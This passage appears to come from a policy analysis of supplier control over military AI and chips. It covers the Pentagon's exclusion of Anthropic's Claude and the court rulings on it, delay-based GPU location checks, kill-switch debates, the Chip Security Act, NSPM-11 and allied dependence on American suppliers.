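The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result on the other designation, upholding the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Whitford's *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'* (2026).

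The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, so as of early December the Pentagon could still exclude Claude under Section 4713. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and no decision appears to have been published. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the government.

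### Is the ability to alter a product a security risk?

The Pentagon's supporters argue that a supplier can be dangerous even if it cannot shut a system down remotely. Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, and tests may not reveal everything the company has put in. During the hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, suggested setting aside the fear of a remote shutdown. "The model is unpredictable," he said, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer also said the company might add new limits on use.

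Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the Pentagon cannot depend on a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses. His concern is reasonable, since an army needs to know before a war whether a supplier will support its equipment. But the Pentagon could address it by choosing another supplier, which Lin's ruling left it free to do.

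Anthropic replies that the appeals ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also says that Hegseth wrongly skipped the notice and chance to respond that Section 4713 normally requires. CCIA, a technology trade association, makes a similar complaint about the ruling's reach in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It had supported Anthropic in court, and its members would benefit from a narrower law.

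The disagreement matters for hardware because almost every supplier can alter its next product. Nvidia writes new firmware for its GPUs, and server makers write it for their management controllers. If this ability were enough to justify exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude nearly any company that supplies its AI systems. It is a good reason to test every update, but it does not help a buyer choose between suppliers that all have it.

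Evidence about a supplier's intentions would be more useful. Intelligence that a foreign government had given a chipmaker secret orders would justify a designation even if nobody had found an altered chip. A public argument over contract terms is much weaker evidence, because a saboteur would be more likely to accept the customer's terms to avoid attention.

Officials can use designations without proof of a backdoor, which makes them useful in an emergency but easy to misuse. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether secret evidence justifies an exclusion or whether an official is punishing a critic. Companies that fear exclusion might also hesitate to tell the Pentagon about problems with their products. A ban by Congress is slower but more predictable. Section 5949 gave suppliers five years to find other chips, while Anthropic's exclusion took effect immediately.

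## Remote controls that makers build in, and who may use them

A buyer that has accepted a supplier must still decide how much control the supplier may keep after delivery. Many machines can take instructions from their maker for as long as they run. A buyer may distrust these remote controls even when the maker discloses them, because whoever holds them could use them against the owner.

| Function | Ordinary purpose | What an owner may fear |
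|---|---|---|
| Location check | Show that a chip has not gone to a banned country | Outsiders learn where an army keeps its computers |
| Expiring licence | Collect fees or enforce rules | The machine stops when nobody renews the licence |
| Remote update | Repair faults | New firmware changes what the machine does |
| Remote shutdown | Disable stolen equipment | An enemy, or the maker's own government, uses it in a war |

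An expiring licence can stop a machine without anyone sending a command. The device holds a signed permission with an end date or a fixed allowance of work, and slows down or stops when the permission runs out. Nvidia's vGPU software, which lets several users share a GPU, already slows down if it cannot get a licence. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, described a stricter version for export control, in which the chip itself would count down its allowance.

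Suppose an army has 10,000 GPUs with 30-day licences that expire evenly over the month. If renewals stopped, about 333 GPUs would stop working each day, and none would work after a month. A remote shutdown could be much faster, because anyone who stole the key that authorises it might disable all 10,000 at once.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

A location check can use the time a chip takes to reply to a message. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a signal can cover at most about 100 km out and back in that time. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip's distance from the landmark in kilometres is at most

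d = 100 × t

A chip that answers a landmark in Singapore within 3 milliseconds is therefore no more than 300 km away. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 20 milliseconds. Radio signals travel through air about 1.5 times as fast as light in fibre, but even a direct radio link would take more than 13 milliseconds.

The formula gives only a maximum distance. If a busy network delayed the reply to 25 milliseconds, the chip could be right beside the landmark or in southern China. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area, but Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the location is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is usually enough to identify the country, though perhaps not near a border.

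A smuggler cannot make a distant chip reply faster, but could copy the chip's secret key into a machine near the landmark. *TEE.fail* reports extracting a comparable key from an Intel server. The location check also doesn't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, and those GPUs would pass the check.

### China's complaint against Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a GPU designed for the Chinese market within American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

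Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no kill switches either and should never have any. He rejected a comparison with phone features that find or erase a lost device, because those are optional software that the user controls.

The regulator does not appear to have published any technical evidence for its accusation. Outsiders cannot fully check Nvidia's denial either, since nobody has publicly inspected a whole modern GPU. But the American plans were real. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported in May 2025 that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, was preparing a bill to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. He said that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed.

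China then restricted purchases of foreign AI chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres had to use Chinese AI chips. China later relaxed the policy slightly. A January 2026 Reuters report, summarised in the Washington Examiner, said it had allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy the H200, a more powerful GPU than the H20.

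Beijing has published no general rule on these purchases, so it is unclear how many American chips it would accept in December 2026. In early December, American officials were still deciding on H200 sales to China case by case (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

China's behaviour is weak evidence about what the chips contain. China wants its own chip industry to grow, and a security warning helps Chinese chipmakers whether or not it is true. If regulators were sure the H20 had a backdoor, it would also be odd to approve other Nvidia chips six months later, unless they thought the approved companies could manage the risk.

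### The American bills

The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, introduced in May 2025 and Foster co-sponsored. The original bill would have required location checks within 180 days. It would also have had officials study ways to change how smuggled chips work. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a redraft dated two weeks before China summoned Nvidia, extended the deadline to a year. Under a clause added in the redraft, the bill does not direct officials to require a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area.

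In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Its chairman, Brian Mast, argued that exporters need confidence that advanced chips will not reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

In June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed adding a version to the annual defence bill. It would apply to data-centre AI chips sent abroad and exempt chips in the United States. Exporters could use on-site audits, regular confirmations from an American company that controls the chips, or location checks based on signal delay. The Commerce Department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and user.

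As safeguards, the June version requires no physical changes to the chip and directs officials to study whether stronger measures would create new vulnerabilities. But its clause on kill switches offers limited protection. Under the clause, nothing in the section directs officials to require a kill switch, but the clause does not forbid them from requiring one. Another part lets the Commerce Department require "enhanced" measures later, perhaps around 2030. A foreign buyer could reasonably worry that a GPU bought with a harmless location check might eventually need firmware that does more.

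The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December, and the final wording may differ from Huizenga's June version. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported the next day that the House's final version included the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. For at least 18 months, the same package would block sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so the location checks would mainly affect buyers in other countries, from which smugglers might send chips to China. Beijing had denounced the package in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

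### Nvidia's own location software

Nvidia has moved closer to the lawmakers' position. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, and noted that one Nvidia system weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smuggling was happening, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

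The industry publicly objected to the bill partly on technical grounds. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster says Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could meet those requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

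By then Nvidia had a tool that could do some of this work, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025. The software helps customers monitor the condition of their GPUs and can show which country the GPUs are in. It estimates location from the servers' operating data and signal delays, and covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

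At first customers could choose whether to install it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the software at "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. Martin (2026) reported the plan in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, when Nvidia had not given a start date. Public descriptions of the tool do not mention any way to stop a GPU, but the requirement weakens Reber's comparison with a lost phone because these customers will no longer be able to refuse the tracking.

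### Should exported chips help enforce the rules?

Supporters argue that location checks could let the United States export more chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group, says that without them officials must choose between broad restrictions, which push customers towards Chinese chips, and larger exports that smugglers can exploit. It also says that checks that measure signal delay protect privacy. The delay reveals only a distance, not the AI model on the chip or its data, but the check must also identify the chip, and a record linking the chip's location to its owner's name is much more sensitive than the distance alone.

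Other researchers want controls that several governments could trust. In 2025 Petrie and colleagues proposed adding a separate processor to AI accelerators to check whether users were following agreed rules. The processor would sit inside a tamper-resistant case. Its design would be open source, so a foreign buyer could examine it, but the buyer would still have to confirm that the factory had built the published design and added nothing else.

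Remote shutdown has sometimes worked as intended. In 2022, CNN reported that Russian soldiers had stolen farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a dealer in occupied Ukraine and taken some to Chechnya, where the thieves found that someone had locked them remotely. A similar function could make smuggled GPUs worthless.

Critics reply that any such control is a weakness that someone else could exploit. Reber cited the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the United States promoted in the 1990s. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass that access and still use the encryption. An attack on Viasat, an American satellite company, better illustrates the danger to an army. As Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, attackers broke into the management network of Viasat's KA-SAT service and sent legitimate commands that overwrote part of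 its modems' memory. Tens of thousands of modems failed, including some used by Ukraine's armed forces. Western governments blamed Russia for the attack.

These cases support location checks that only report a problem more than they support automatic shutdown. Suppose 100,000 GPUs are checked every day and 0.1% fail because of ordinary network faults. Reporting those failures would give investigators 100 false alarms a day, which is a nuisance. Automatic shutdown would stop 100 GPUs a day belonging to innocent customers, and an attacker who disrupted the landmarks could stop far more.

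Critics also warn that foreign buyers will switch to other suppliers. China's purchasing limits show that this is possible, although China had other reasons to favour its own chips. Most other countries have no comparable chip industry, so they would find it harder to switch, and some might accept location checks in return for easier access to the newest GPUs.

### The American rule against vendor shutdown

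The United States has told its own forces not to accept the kind of control that worries foreign buyers. The White House memorandum NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block the use of an AI system the military depends on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Pentagon raised a similar concern in its dispute with Anthropic.

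Agencies may meet this requirement "through contractual clauses or other means". A contract can forbid a company to use a shutdown function, but it cannot remove the function or bind a hacker. NSPM-11 tells officials to end contracts with companies whose conduct has repeatedly broken its policies, so a company that kept a shutdown function but never used it might not lose its contract. Officials can also grant waivers of up to a year.

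Officials could check the rule in hardware by listing every part of a system that accepts outside commands or needs outside approval. They could then disconnect the system from all its suppliers, move its clocks past every known expiry date and see whether it keeps working. This test might reveal an overlooked licence. It might also show that the system rejects any GPU whose certificate Nvidia has withdrawn, which would let Nvidia take GPUs out of service remotely. An agency could prevent that by keeping its own list of accepted GPUs.

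The government could require two signatures on a firmware update, one from the maker and one from the government's own testers, before a machine installs it. The maker would have to build the check for the second signature into the device. Until it did, administrators would have to block unapproved updates themselves, including any that arrive through the management controller.

None of these measures would find a hidden circuit with its own timer. An agency also cannot literally meet the rule for adversaries, because they can attack a building or its power supply. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* notes that Iranian drones cut power to Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates earlier in 2026. An agency can realistically show that it has found and controlled every disclosed function, and that people can do the work if the system stops.

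NSPM-11 does not directly conflict with the Chip Security Act. A check that only reports a chip's location does not disable it, and chips in the United States would be exempt. But Nvidia sells much the same GPUs at home and abroad. If Congress later required a shutdown circuit in exported chips, Nvidia would have to make separate versions or put the circuit in American military machines too. Huizenga's June version of the bill also does not explicitly exempt American forces' computers overseas, although the Commerce Department could vary the requirements by region and by owner.

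### What allied armed forces fear

An allied government could copy NSPM-11 almost word for word and apply it to American companies. Allies have already argued about American control over the F-35 fighter jet. In March 2025, after Washington suspended military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, European politicians asked whether it could also switch off their F-35s. The Pentagon's F-35 office said the jet had no kill switch, but its users depend on the United States for software updates, spare parts and data about enemy radars. The fear of losing access had some basis, because the American government also temporarily blocked Ukraine from a service that supplied commercial satellite images.

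Portugal's defence minister cited American unpredictability as a reason to be cautious about buying the F-35, and the chairman of the Danish parliament's defence committee said he regretted his country's choice of the jet. Denmark still ordered 16 more that October. Allies seem to dislike depending on the United States but often find the alternatives worse.

Some allies have made a similar compromise with computers. In 2024 France chose Orange, a French company, and the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise to build a classified military AI supercomputer. It has no internet connection, and French staff with security clearances maintain it. In 2025 the German armed forces' IT company ordered a Google cloud system that runs in the military's own data centres, cut off from Google's network. Both systems still need new firmware and replacement parts, but a cutoff would take effect slowly.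 An ally with 1,000 GPUs that lost 5% of them a year and could buy no more would still have about 770 after five years.

An isolated machine also cannot reply over the internet to a landmark server that checks its location. Under Huizenga's June version, an ally might instead have to admit auditors to a secret site or let an American company control the chips. If the Commerce Department kept a full record of locations and users, a spy who stole it would know which machines belonged to which army, which would defeat the purpose of buying anonymously. The department could reduce this danger by letting trusted allies audit their own machines and report only that none were missing.
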